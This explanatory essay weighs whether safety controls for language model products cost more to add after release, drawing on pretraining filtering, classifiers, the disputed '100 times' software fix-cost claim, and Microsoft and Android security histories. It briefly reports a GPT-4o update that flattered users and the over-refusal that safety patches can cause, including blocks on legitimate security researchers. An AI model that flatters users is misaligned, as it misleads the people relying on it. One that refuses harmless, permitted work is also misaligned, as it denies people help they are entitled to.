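# The Cost of Adding Safety Controls to Language Model Products After Release

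## What it means to add safety to a product already in use

A language model product is software built around a language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text of its own. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are examples. A safety control is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from such a product, including training choices, filters, permissions and age checks. A control is built in if it was part of the product's design or training before release. For example, when OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, every video carried a visible watermark and hidden data about its origin, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). Retrofitting means adding a safety control, or substantially redesigning one, after release. Companies often do this because something has gone wrong.

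Many people who build or sell these systems believe that adding a control after release costs far more than including it from the start. Lumenova AI, a vendor, makes the longest case for this view. Its article *Why Retrofitting Agentic AI Guardrails Costs More Than Building Them* (2026) concerns agents, which are language model products that take actions with tools, such as sending messages or changing files. The article argues that a company adding controls late must rebuild the agent's identity, permissions and activity logs while the agent keeps working. It claims, without giving a source, that preparing for an audit after the fact "routinely doubles" spending on compliance. This is its only figure that compares early and late costs. It also cites a $47,000 bill run up by four agents stuck in a conversation loop for 11 days, which supports having a spending limit but doesn't show whether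 the limit would have been cheaper to write before launch. The article then promotes the company's own platform, which it says can govern agents already in use with "only minor instrumentation work". That claim weakens the article's argument, because it implies that retrofitting is cheap, at least for Lumenova AI's customers.

Engineers also say that safety is harder to add later than to build in. Andrew Singletary, who runs a robot-safety software company, calls retrofitting "exponentially more complex" in Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025). The article is about robots and contains no cost data. A practitioner writes in the newsletter Agentic Congruence that a control designed into a process costs money once, while a retrofitted one takes engineering hours "every month, forever". The writer mentions having done the arithmetic on many projects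 but does not show it. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in a speech that the country "cannot rely on our ability to retro-fit security" into AI, but she gave no cost figures either (*Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, 2023).

Late changes might still cost more, even though the measurements are missing, because customers and other software come to depend on a product as it is. But "a safety control" can mean very different kinds of work, and how much more a late change costs depends heavily on which kind a company has to do.

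### Where a control can sit

The deepest place to add a safety control is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. A developer who wants a model to know little about a subject such as making pathogens can remove that material before the model is trained on it. In the method described in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), a classifier labels the text, and the developer removes what it flags, trains the model on the rest and tests what the model can do. Before release, this adds labeling and filtering to a training run that the developer would pay for anyway, but after release it requires another run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) puts the most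 expensive single run as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, though such estimates are very uncertain.

A developer can avoid that expense by altering the finished model. "Unlearning" methods try to remove specific knowledge after training, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its report on safety measures that a little further training on a small dataset may bring the knowledge back. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to make models resist such tampering, cites research in which measures introduced earlier in training generally held up better. Another method also removes knowledge after training, but it works only if the developer planned for it from the start. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains that some researchers confine risky knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so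 that the developer can cut that part out before deployment and keep a complete version for trusted users.

Post-training is the later training that shapes how a pretrained model answers, including what it refuses. Large developers repeat it often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, each with new post-training. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write responses, scores them on several measures, and adjusts the model to favor responses that score well. Finally, it runs automated tests, has staff try the model, checks its safety, and tests it with a small share of users. A safety change made through post-training can therefore go into an update that the developer was going to make anyway. But developers who patch a model against new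 tricks can also make it refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. The Frontier Model Forum gives medical questions as an example.

The system prompt is far easier to change. It contains the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's message, so changing it means editing text. When one of those GPT-4o updates turned out to flatter users, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt to reduce the flattery. Restoring the previous model took about another 24 hours.

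Classifiers are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Because they sit outside the main model, they are well suited to being added after release. The work needed to change them later depends on their design. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier is trained on thousands of labeled examples without the written policy behind the labels, so a new policy requires new training. The newer kind that OpenAI released takes the policy as input with each text it checks, so its operator can change the rules by rewriting them. This requires more computing per check, and a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

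Permissions limit what an agent can access and do. A company can run the agent in an isolated environment, limit the files it can open, or require a person's approval before it runs code. Tightening these limits may take only a new setting if the product already has a permission system, but a company whose agents all share one account with full access faces something like the rebuild that Lumenova AI describes.

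Product features such as age checks change who can use a model and how, without changing the model itself. They are difficult to add after release because they affect people who already use the product. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned four providers of AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. Character.AI then introduced age checks for Australian users and removed chat from its version for under-18s. Chub AI withdrew from Australia.

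### Retrofits, patches and new versions

Safety controls need upkeep no matter when they were added. Anthropic (2026), in its September threat report, describes shutting down misuse of its models and using what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Even a company that built in every control before launch would have to do this kind of routine patching. Some changes after launch are also planned. OpenAI often releases a model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use it. A retrofit is a larger change that adds a kind of control the product did not have, or alters an existing one so much that the product becomes a different one for its users.

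A safety control built into a new model is still a retrofit if the model goes into a product already in use, because a retrofit is a change to a product. Suppose a company trains its next model to refuse more kinds of request, then releases that model in its existing chatbot. The engineers may have added the control when it was cheapest to do so, but the chatbot still has the same accounts, connected software and users, some of whom relied on what it will now refuse to do.

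Claude's controls on hacking are a hard case. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with six new "probes" that look for signs of cyber misuse. The company said it might also block requests in real time "in the near future". Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic expected this to cause friction for legitimate security researchers. The next version, Opus 4.7, arrived in April with safeguards that automatically block high-risk requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*.

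Anthropic planned the control before it released Opus 4.6 and shipped it with Opus 4.7. The blocking was part of Opus 4.7 from the start, but it was a retrofit to the product, because security professionals were already using Claude for work that was now blocked. The early planning probably saved engineering time, since Anthropic had months of experience with its detectors before it shipped the blocking. It did much less for the users. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* says that people who test systems for weaknesses should apply for an exemption, but that Anthropic will sometimes turn down eligible applicants and that approved users may still run into blocks. The definition depends on when a control starts to work, because a control that is only planned doesn't protect anyone.

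### The costs to count

People who make the common claim usually mean the engineering cost of designing, writing and testing the control and fitting it to the existing product. Running the control can also be expensive. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total computing to models that reason about safety. Running costs weaken the contrast that Agentic Congruence draws, because a classifier built in from the start incurs them too. A retrofit costs more to run only if it is clumsier, for example if staff must review by hand what a better design would have handled automatically.

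Lost usefulness is the value of the harmless work that a control prevents. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, calls it a "safety penalty" and advises security teams to track how often models refuse their requests. Early controls also cause this loss, and for longer, because they start blocking work sooner.

Two other problems arise mostly when controls are added after release. Users may have to prove their age, apply for exemptions or rebuild a process that used to run unattended. The company may also withdraw features or the whole product, as Character.AI did with chat for minors and Chub AI did with its Australian service. A company that had never offered the feature would have had nothing to withdraw, but it would also have missed whatever the feature earned before it was withdrawn.

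Finally, people may be harmed before the controls are added. This harm can exceed all the other costs and is the hardest to express in money. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025 and released a version for teenagers in August 2026. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company faced a lawsuit from the family of a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with the chatbot.

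### Why the comparison is hard

Ideally, a researcher would measure the penalty for adding a control late by comparing two versions of the same product, one with the control built in and one with it added later, with the same users and the same attackers. Companies don't build their products twice, so researchers have to compare different companies. Those that plan ahead may also have more money and better engineers, and so have fewer accidents regardless of when they add controls. For example, Lumenova AI cites IBM's finding that data breaches cost an average of $4.63 million at organizations where staff used a lot of unapproved AI, but such organizations probably have looser security in general.

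The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Agentic Congruence discusses a survey by the communications company Sinch in which 81% of the organizations with the most mature guardrails had rolled back an agent, meaning that they withdrew it or returned to an earlier version. That was above the average for all organizations. Agentic Congruence and Sinch attribute the higher rate to mature teams noticing failures sooner, rather than to guardrails causing failures. Those teams may also run more agents, give them riskier jobs, or have built their guardrails because of an earlier failure. A single survey of this kind cannot separate these explanations.

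The controls also differ. Companies build in protection against the harms they can foresee and retrofit protection against the ones that surprise them, so the late group may contain the harder problems. Howell (2026) makes this point in *Is “Safety by Design” Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World?* against regulators who want harms designed out in advance. Howell argues that makers and users of a new thing learn together what it does, and notes that the first playgrounds had no safety matting. OpenAI's experience lends this some support. The company wrote in 2025 that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much of even a year earlier. Surprise is a weaker excuse where the harm was easy to predict, as it was with children trying a popular chatbot.

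Training experiments come closest to the ideal comparison, because researchers can train the same small model several times and vary only the timing or strength of a safety measure. The protein study compares different levels of data filtering and measures how much computing an attacker would need to restore the lost ability. It doesn't measure engineers' hours, customer annoyance or harm.

### A worked example

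Some simple arithmetic shows what would have to be true for early building to pay. Say that a control costs B if the company builds it now. If the company waits, there is a probability p that an incident forces it to add the control later, at k times the price, and the incident itself does harm H. The expected cost of waiting is p(kB + H), so building early is cheaper when

B < p(kB + H).

A hypothetical company sells an assistant that sends email. Adding a step in which a person approves each message would cost $100,000 before launch and $300,000 afterward, because customers will have set up processes that send mail unattended. The company estimates a 20% chance that an incident will force it to add the step after launch. If the incident would do $100,000 of harm, waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × ($300,000 + $100,000), or $80,000, and is the cheaper choice. If the harm would be $500,000,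 the expected cost of waiting rises to $160,000, and the company should add the step before launch. The two choices cost the same when the harm is $200,000.

In both cases the retrofit costs three times as much as building the control early (k = 3), yet waiting is still the right choice in one of them. If waiting caused no harm, building early would save money only if k were above 5, because the company has a one-in-five chance of needing the control. If k were 100, a figure often quoted for software faults, building early would be justified at any probability above 1%, even if waiting caused no harm. k may be close to 1 for a system prompt, but it could be enormous for pretraining.

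The example makes several generous assumptions, the first being that the early control works perfectly. If it prevented only half of the incidents, and the rest cost as much as before, building early would save an expected $80,000 instead of $160,000, and waiting would be cheaper even with $500,000 of harm at stake. The example also assumes that a late control works as well as an early one, that one incident is enough to prompt the fix, and that running costs and lost usefulness are the same either way. In fact, an early control brings both from the first day, including in the four cases out of five where no incident would have occurred. The company must also know p and H before launch, and Howell doubts that it can. H has to include the losses of users and bystanders, because a company that counts only what it would itself pay will set H too low and wait too often.

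## The claim that late software fixes cost 100 times more

The ratio of 100 comes from software projects of the 1970s. Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American defense contractor TRW, published data on the company's projects in 1976. In his 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*, he plotted them with figures from other organizations on a single curve. O'Reilly's *How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, an extract from a later chapter by Boehm, lists the main sources as IBM, the telephone company GTE, TRW and Bell Labs' Safeguard missile defense project. In these large projects, a change made after delivery cost about 100 times as much as one made during the requirements phase, when developers were still deciding what the software should do.

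Boehm later qualified the figure. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that late fixes are "often" 100 times more expensive, adding "often" partly because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5. In *An Ounce of Prevention*, McConnell (2001) cited a 1988 estimate by Boehm and Philip Papaccio that mistakes in requirements cost 50 to 200 times more to fix late.

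Nobody can now check the original curve because the four 1970s studies behind it were published without their individual data points, as Menzies, Nichols and colleagues note in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016). In two of the studies, it isn't clear whether "cost" means hours of work or money.

The usual explanation for the rise in cost is that later work builds on earlier work. Developers who notice a mistake in the requirements immediately can rewrite a sentence, but if they notice it during testing, they must also redo and retest the design, code, documentation and training material based on it (Boehm, 1983, *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*). McConnell gives the example of a one-sentence change in the requirements that affects hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of the user manual.

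If this explanation is right, the cost of a fix depends on how much other work relies on the mistake, not on time alone. A misspelled menu item should cost about the same to correct in any year, while a bad decision about how the system stores its data should get more expensive to fix as long as developers keep building on it. So this explanation gives no reason to expect the same ratio for all faults.

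Developers can also try to keep the cost of changes from rising steeply over a project. Kent Beck designed Extreme Programming, a method in which teams work in short cycles and revise their code constantly, on the premise that this cost rises only slowly. If so, a team should make decisions as late as it can and build only what it needs now. O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?* quotes Beck's warning that a steep rise would make the method impossible. A company that releases a chatbot and adds safety controls when problems appear relies on much the same premise.

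### The chart credited to IBM

The most widely circulated version of the claim online is a bar chart credited to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". In the chart, a mistake that costs 1 unit to fix during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and up to 100 after release.

Hillel Wayne, a software writer, looked for the study and reported in *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (Computer Things, 2021) that it doesn't exist. Wayne relied on an exhaustive search by Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about poorly supported claims in software engineering. Bossavit found that the institute was an internal training program at IBM and did no research. The earliest source found is a set of IBM course notes from 1981, which Roger Pressman cited in a popular textbook. Any project data behind the notes would be at least 45 years old.

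Later writers described the course notes as an IBM study. One 2006 article stated that a mistake found after release costs up to 100 times more than one found during maintenance. This makes no sense, because maintenance happens after release, but academics have copied the sentence into their own papers. Another chart of this kind lost its original label when it was copied. Bossavit's *Diseased disciplines* gives that label, which shows that the chart covered only mistakes in requirements.

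Even careful organizations have relied on weak sources. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) estimated for NASA how the cost of fixing errors rises during a project. They used three methods, one of them based on a hypothetical project, and listed nine earlier estimates. Menzies and colleagues checked these and found that only one, from Boehm's 1981 book, was based on real data from multiple projects. Four were fictitious examples and one was a pen-and-paper exercise. The steepest estimate, in which costs grew tenfold at every phase, was given without a source.

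### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues use the term "delayed issue effect" for the general belief that a software fault takes much more effort to fix the longer it stays in the system. They tested this belief on records from 171 commercial projects conducted between 2006 and 2014. It was the largest study of the question they knew of at the time.

All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers keep unusually detailed records. They time their work with an electronic stopwatch and subtract interruptions. They also log the phases in which each fault was introduced and removed. A fault is anything corrected after the author considers the work finished, so a typing error found in review counts. About a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation.

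The researchers divided all the time spent on a task, such as a review or a test, by the number of faults it uncovered. For example, if three people each spend 30 minutes on a review and find nine faults, each fault counts as 10 minutes. This includes the time spent finding the fault, fixing it and checking the fix. The researchers did not use the developers' own estimates of how long each fix took, because those left out time spent on work such as meetings and running tests. Their method can exaggerate the time late fixes take, because a long test that finds only two faults makes both look time-consuming, so a result showing no increase for later fixes is more convincing. However, it can also hide one very time-consuming fault among many trivial ones in the same task.

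The paper's definition of the effect is strict. Fixing a fault in a given phase must take more time than the fix times for all the earlier phases added together:

m<sub>j</sub> > m<sub>1</sub> + m<sub>2</sub> + … + m<sub>j−1</sub>

To meet the definition, a fix that takes 10 minutes in each of the first three phases must take more than 30 in the fourth. A cost that starts at 1 and meets the definition at every phase must pass 2 in the third phase, 4 in the fourth and 8 in the fifth, roughly doubling each time. A cost that grew by half at each phase would be 17 times its starting level by the eighth phase and still not qualify, although most companies would consider a 17-fold increase a good reason to fix things early.

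The result doesn't depend on this definition alone. The researchers also used a statistical procedure called Scott-Knott to check whether fix times differed between phases at all. They took the faults introduced in one phase and grouped them by the phase in which developers removed them, keeping only groups of at least 30 faults. The procedure splits these groups into the two sets that differ most. It accepts the split only if the difference is significant at 99% confidence and large enough that a fault picked at random from one set takes longer to fix than one from the other at least 60% of the time. It then repeats the process within each set. Groups that it cannot separate get the same rank.

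The table below shows the median time to fix a fault, in minutes. The "first check" is the earliest review or inspection with enough data. Unit tests cover small pieces of code, integration tests cover the pieces working together, and system tests cover the whole product. A dash marks a group that the paper does not report.

| Phase in which the fault arose | First check | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
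|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The only statistically significant difference was that faults from the planning phase took three times as long to fix in unit testing as in the first check. For requirements faults, the 90th-percentile fix time rose only threefold as well, from 42 minutes at the first check to 126 minutes in system testing.

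Menzies and colleagues conclude that their data held "no trace" of the delayed issue effect. That is true of the effect as they define it, but too strong a description of the numbers. In all four rows with integration test data, the median fix time is higher at integration test than at the first check, and the largest increase is for requirements faults, as Boehm's explanation predicts. Fix times varied so much that the statistical test could have missed a real twofold or threefold rise, though it could not have missed a hundredfold one.

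### What the 171 projects leave out

Most of the projects were small, with a median of six people, 61 days and about 4,200 lines of code. A few lasted far longer, but the researchers could not test them separately because the largest subsets of similar projects contained only 17 and 12. Boehm had never claimed a hundredfold rise for small systems.

The projects also all used the same development method, the Team Software Process. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University created and promotes it, and employed two of the paper's four authors, as disclosed in the paper. A larger problem is that the method is designed to catch mistakes early, and developers in these projects removed 44% of faults before coding began. The flat costs in these projects may show that disciplined teams can keep late fixes from costing more, in which case we can learn little from them about teams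 that rush.

Finally, the records stop before delivery. The authors reply that the older studies found steep rises well before that point, with the cost of a fix in large projects growing 100-fold before customers received the code. The data are therefore a fair test of Boehm's curve, but they don't cover fixes to a product that people already use, which is what a company must make when it retrofits a safety control.

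### Reports from larger systems

The best support for a very steep rise comes from large companies. At workshops that Forrest Shull and colleagues described in 2002, a participant from IBM reported that faults in large projects cost 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, and one from Toshiba reported 137 times as much. Both figures are close to Boehm's and more recent. But neither company provided the raw data, so nobody can tell which faults they counted or whether a few very expensive ones raised the average.

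Menzies and colleagues found other reports of a steep rise, with similar gaps. A 1995 report from the telecommunications company Nortel described an exponential increase in the cost of patching software in the field, compared with fixing it in system testing. A 2007 study of 19 organizations also found an exponential rise, but it seems to have relied on a survey. The developers of one 500,000-line Extreme Programming project reported that rework became more expensive as the project grew. This counts against Beck's premise, though their account is anecdotal.

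Other large organizations reported much smaller increases. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain noncritical faults took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. Hughes Aircraft published tables covering more than 66,000 faults, in which costs did not grow exponentially and sometimes did not grow at all. The raw data for these reports are also missing, so they are no easier to verify than the reports of steep increases.

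The most informative case is a missile defense system with a million lines of code, which Walker Royce described in a 1998 book. A hundredfold rise would be most likely in a large, safety-critical system like this one, but the cost of fixes rose slowly during coding and testing. Changes to the design, including the architecture (how the system's main parts fit together), took about twice as much effort as other changes. Boehm attributed the slow rise to the team's early work on the riskiest parts of the architecture. Boehm and Basili add that a good architecture confines most fixes to small, separate modules. The developers didn't need to get everything right at the start, as long as they had a structure they could change cheaply later.

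### Newer data

The most direct follow-up uses records from the same development method. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) describes 45 projects, mostly from the 2010s, with about 35,000 logged faults. Nichols, who collected the data, was also an author of the 2016 paper. The 2021 paper analyzes how well developers estimate their work, but Jones's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* examines 7,000 faults from one of the projects, which produced safety-critical software.

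Jones found that the time to fix a fault rose roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. A fault found four phases later would take about twice as long to fix as one found a single phase later, and one found nine phases later about three times as long. This finding comes from a single project and assumes that every step between phases counts equally, which Jones admits is a simplification. Still, it fits the mild increases in the 2016 medians better than a flat line or Boehm's curve does.

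*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compares 7,128 faults that surfaced after release with an equal number that developers caught before release in the same open-source projects. In projects written in C or C++, the median time to close a report was 14 days for faults caught before release and 25 days for those found afterward. In Java projects, the medians were 14 and 28 days. The size and complexity of the code changes differed only slightly between the two groups.

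Twice as many days may not mean twice as much work, since a report can sit untouched for weeks, especially in a volunteer-run project, and the number of people involved barely changed. The researchers also classified faults partly by whether the report read like a user's complaint, and outsiders' complaints may take longer to resolve wherever the fault lies. But open-source developers don't have to compensate customers or negotiate with them, so a company might face costs that these figures don't include.

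A more basic problem with all of these comparisons is that faults that escape testing differ from faults that testing catches. Cotroneo and colleagues found that escaped faults tend to be in older code and, in C and C++, also in code that developers have changed more often. Such faults might have taken longer to fix even if someone had found them before release, and no study here compares fixing the same fault before and after release.

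### Which late changes are likely to be expensive

Wayne tentatively believes that late faults cost more, despite the IBM chart. His main evidence is a study by Dewayne Perry of the faults that took longest to fix, at six days or more. They included features that interfered with one another and poor performance across the whole system. These are design problems, and Wayne thinks developers can catch them more easily while writing requirements or modeling the system than while coding. He says he has not checked these papers for major errors, and he has an interest in the answer because he teaches design-checking methods for a living. But his conclusion is consistent with Royce's figures and Boehm's original explanation, both of which suggest that a late change is most expensive when many other parts of the system depend on what has to change.

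The evidence doesn't support a single multiplier for all software. For ordinary faults in small systems, the measured cost increases are mostly below threefold. Large systems with poor architecture may well have much larger increases, but the only ratios above 100 come from reports that nobody can check.

The size of the multiplier matters to a company deciding what to do before launch. If late fixes cost 100 times as much as early ones, almost any precaution would be justified. But if they cost twice as much, and waiting does no other harm, acting early saves money only if the company is more likely than not to need the fix.

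Finding problems early also costs money, which the simple ratios leave out. Jones notes that people who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try running software, and that some mistakes appear only when developers put the parts together. Boehm and Basili estimate that highly dependable software costs about 50% more per instruction to develop than software of low dependability. It is cheaper to maintain, but over a typical lifetime the two kinds cost about the same to develop and maintain.

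Boehm and Basili consider a commercial billing system of average dependability, whose faults cost its owner about as much in lost sales, lost working time and lawsuits as the software itself. They estimate that the total cost of owning a low-dependability version of such a system would be roughly three times that of a highly dependable one. Failures account for most of that difference, so the case for early care can be strong even where late repairs are cheap.

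## Software security added late and built in early

Attackers look for security flaws, and they can do a great deal of damage before anyone fixes a flaw, even one that takes only an hour to correct. Security engineers therefore want to find flaws before release, even if late fixes are cheap. Their term for this, "shifting left", means moving security work into the early stages of a project instead of relying on a final test, firewalls and patches. The name comes from project diagrams, which usually run from planning on the left to operation on the right.

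*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how Microsoft builds security into software early. Threat modeling takes place during design. The team lists what the software must protect and every interface through which someone could reach it, estimates how likely each kind of harm is, and chooses countermeasures. Nobody has written the code yet, so a countermeasure may require only a change to the design.

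During coding, developers review one another's work, and automated scanners search the source code for known kinds of mistake without running it. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) explains that these scanners connect to developers' editors and to the systems that build and test each change, so a warning can appear soon after someone makes a mistake. Fuzzing feeds malformed input to the running software to see whether it fails. Coding in a safer programming language rules out whole classes of mistake, so reviewers and scanners have less to find.

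Microsoft's security team considered threat modeling the most valuable of these practices. It considered penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a nearly finished product, a poor way to find flaws. If a test found many flaws, the team concluded that the earlier work had failed. Lipner and Howard acknowledge that these rankings are the team's opinions, not measurements.

### An early estimate of the return

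In 2001, Kevin Soo Hoo, Andrew Sudbury and Andrew Jaquith of the security consultancy @stake published an estimate of the financial return on early security work. Bob Ayers, a director at the firm, summarized the findings in SC Media's *Costs Versus Benefits in Securing Your Applications*. Between February 2000 and July 2001, @stake analyzed 45 business applications, including commercial packages and online shops, and traced 70% of their security faults to the design. It estimated that security work during development returned 12% to 21%, with the highest return at the design stage. A company that spent $100,000 would therefore recover that sum and gain another $12,000 to $21,000.

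The estimate appears to be based partly on the disputed fix-cost ratios. In Ayers's example, four faults cost $24,000 to fix during testing and could have cost nearly $160,000 after deployment. That is 6.7 times as much, the same ratio as the step from 15 to 100 in the chart credited to IBM. Ayers doesn't explain the $160,000, but "could have" suggests that @stake calculated it. He also writes that a fix costing $1 during design costs $60 to $100 after release. In a post to a web security mailing list, Gwin (2003) attributed the same ratio to @stake's research and linked to the 2001 paper. Jaquith later co-wrote an article that cited the IBM course notes as a "monograph", as Bossavit points out in *Pressman Ratios*.

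The study is therefore poor evidence that late security fixes cost more. Its finding about design faults is more useful because it comes from applications that @stake examined. But the firm's clients were not a random sample, and it had an interest in showing that security reviews are worth the money.

Better cost data were slow to appear. Fedchak, McGibbon and Vienneau wrote in *Software Project Management for Software Assurance* (2007), a report for the US Air Force, that good, reusable data on the cost of security did not yet exist. In *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016), Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson reprinted a table in which fixes during operation cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as fixes during the requirements phase. They noted that the table covers software in general and that security has few good measures of its own.

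In *Software Security Investment*, Heitzenrater and Simpson present a mathematical model of security spending. The attacker always targets the weakest point, but the defender is unsure where that is. The defender can pay for reviews and tests before release, for defenses afterward, or for both. The score for the return on all this spending is 25.1 with no early work, 34.5 with one design review and one round of tests, and 44.6 with eight reviews and 24 rounds of tests. With 25 of each, it falls to 42.6 because the extra checks cost more than they save. These scores depend on assumptions, including that a review is 60% effective and a test 30%.

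The older model they built on also shows that it can be rational to spend too little on security at first if the defender can respond after an attack, doesn't know which threats are serious, faces no catastrophic attack and can change the defenses cheaply. In the worked example above, these conditions correspond to a low *k* and a low *H*.

### How much work a security fix takes

Few researchers have compared the effort of fixing security faults with that of fixing other faults. Zaman, Adams and Hassan did so for the Firefox browser. Developers fixed security faults much faster than other faults but reopened them more often, and the security fixes involved more developers and more files. The speed probably reflects urgency. The number of developers and files is a better guide to effort, and it suggests that security fixes take more work.

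Most security fixes may still be small. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (2022) examined flaws in the shared code that developers use to build machine-learning systems. It classed 73.9% of the repairs as small, by number of lines changed, and found no link between a flaw's cause and the size of its repair. Lines of code are a rough measure of cost because a company must also test a fix and deliver it to users. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* notes that custom changes by hardware vendors make fixing and testing much more expensive. Neither the Firefox study nor the machine-learning study compares an early fix with a late fix of the same flaw.

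### Microsoft's halt in 2002

In January 2002, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told employees to concentrate on security even if they had to stop work on new features. In February, the Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server system, later named Windows Server 2003. Directions on Microsoft (2002) reported that the halt would last one month, but it lasted two. According to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*, more than 8,500 engineers paused their work to analyze millions of lines of Windows code. They and others also trained in writing secure software.

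By July, Microsoft had spent more than $100 million, or about $12,000 per engineer. Most of that was the cost of developers not writing new code, according to Fisher's *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (2002). By February 2003, spending on the wider security program had reached $200 million, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003). Microsoft also delayed the server system's release. It did not publish an estimate of what the same work would have cost if the engineers had done it throughout development, so the extra cost of doing it late cannot be calculated from the $100 million.

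Lipner and Howard write that the push compressed work that belonged in several stages of development into a short period. It disrupted the product teams' schedules and would have been much harder without active support from top management.

Whether the push was a retrofit depends on the product. Microsoft had not yet released Windows Server 2003, although Redmond Channel Partner pointed out that the review came two years into development and covered code written before security was a priority. In CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner explained that many of the resulting changes also went into an update for Windows XP, which people were already using. The SQL Server (database) and Exchange (email server) teams conducted similar reviews and retrofitted the results into products already on sale through updates.

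Microsoft then turned the push into a permanent set of rules, the Security Development Lifecycle. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner says senior leaders approved them in about 2004. By March 2005, the company was making the rules mandatory for software that handled personal information, connected to a network or was meant for organizations. Product teams had to involve a security adviser from the planning stage, then carry out threat modeling, scanning and code reviews during development. Engineers had to take annual security training. A separate team conducted a final review two to six months before the software was finished.

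Microsoft also kept the late push as a regular step. Lipner and Howard call its original timing a "historical accident", but they came to think it was good practice. A late review covers the finished product, including code left unchanged from earlier versions, which early checks on new work would miss.

Reported flaws fell after the push. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) reports 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000, the previous server system, and 24 for Windows Server 2003. Michael Howard said in an interview that Microsoft published that the newer system had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year. Bulletins for all Microsoft products fell from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004.

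These counts are weak evidence that the security work caused the drop. Lipner and Howard wrote that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims from such small samples. One bulletin can cover several flaws, and the number that outsiders report depends on how hard they look. Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 also differed in their features and default settings. Turning off a feature that few customers need protects them but doesn't improve the code. For SQL Server and Exchange, Microsoft compared equal periods before and after each update. That avoids comparing different products, but outsiders may have already found the easiest flaws in the first period.

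Windows Server 2003 received much of its security work after two years of development, so even if that work caused the drop, the figures wouldn't show that doing it early is better than doing it late. They are better evidence that a company can improve a product late, if it is willing to take thousands of engineers off their regular jobs for two months.

### Safer languages for new Android code

Google built safety into new parts of Android, its phone operating system, and left most of the old parts as they were. Much of Android is written in C and C++. These languages allow a program to read or write memory it should not touch, and attackers can exploit such mistakes to take control of a device. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these mistakes, largely by checking the code before it runs.

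Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019. By 2024 the annual number was below 50, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities also fell. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share was above 70% each year from 2019 to 2021 and has been below 70% each year since. In 2025 it was under 20% for the first time.

Google achieved this without replacing its old code. Its developers were still adding more C++ than they removed, although the net amount they added each year was falling. A likely explanation is that engineers keep finding and fixing flaws in old code, so the total number of flaws falls if new code adds few. Rewriting everything would cost far more and could introduce mistakes into code that years of use had already tested.

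Microsoft's experience led to different advice. In *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*, Howard told developers to "Fix Old Code First". The two approaches may suit different situations, since Microsoft had a lot of code from before security was a priority, while Google could prevent a specific class of mistake in new code. Google has also rewritten some old components where the risk justified it. In Chromium, the open-source project behind its Chrome browser, it replaced the code that reads images, fonts and data from websites, because that code handles untrusted material.

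The new code also seems easier to work with. Vander Stoep reports that Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent 25% less time in review. Google compared only changes by its own Android developers, many of whom use both languages. However, developers may choose Rust for separate new components, which are easier to write than changes to tangled old code. The figures don't include the cost of training engineers and preparing Android for a new language.

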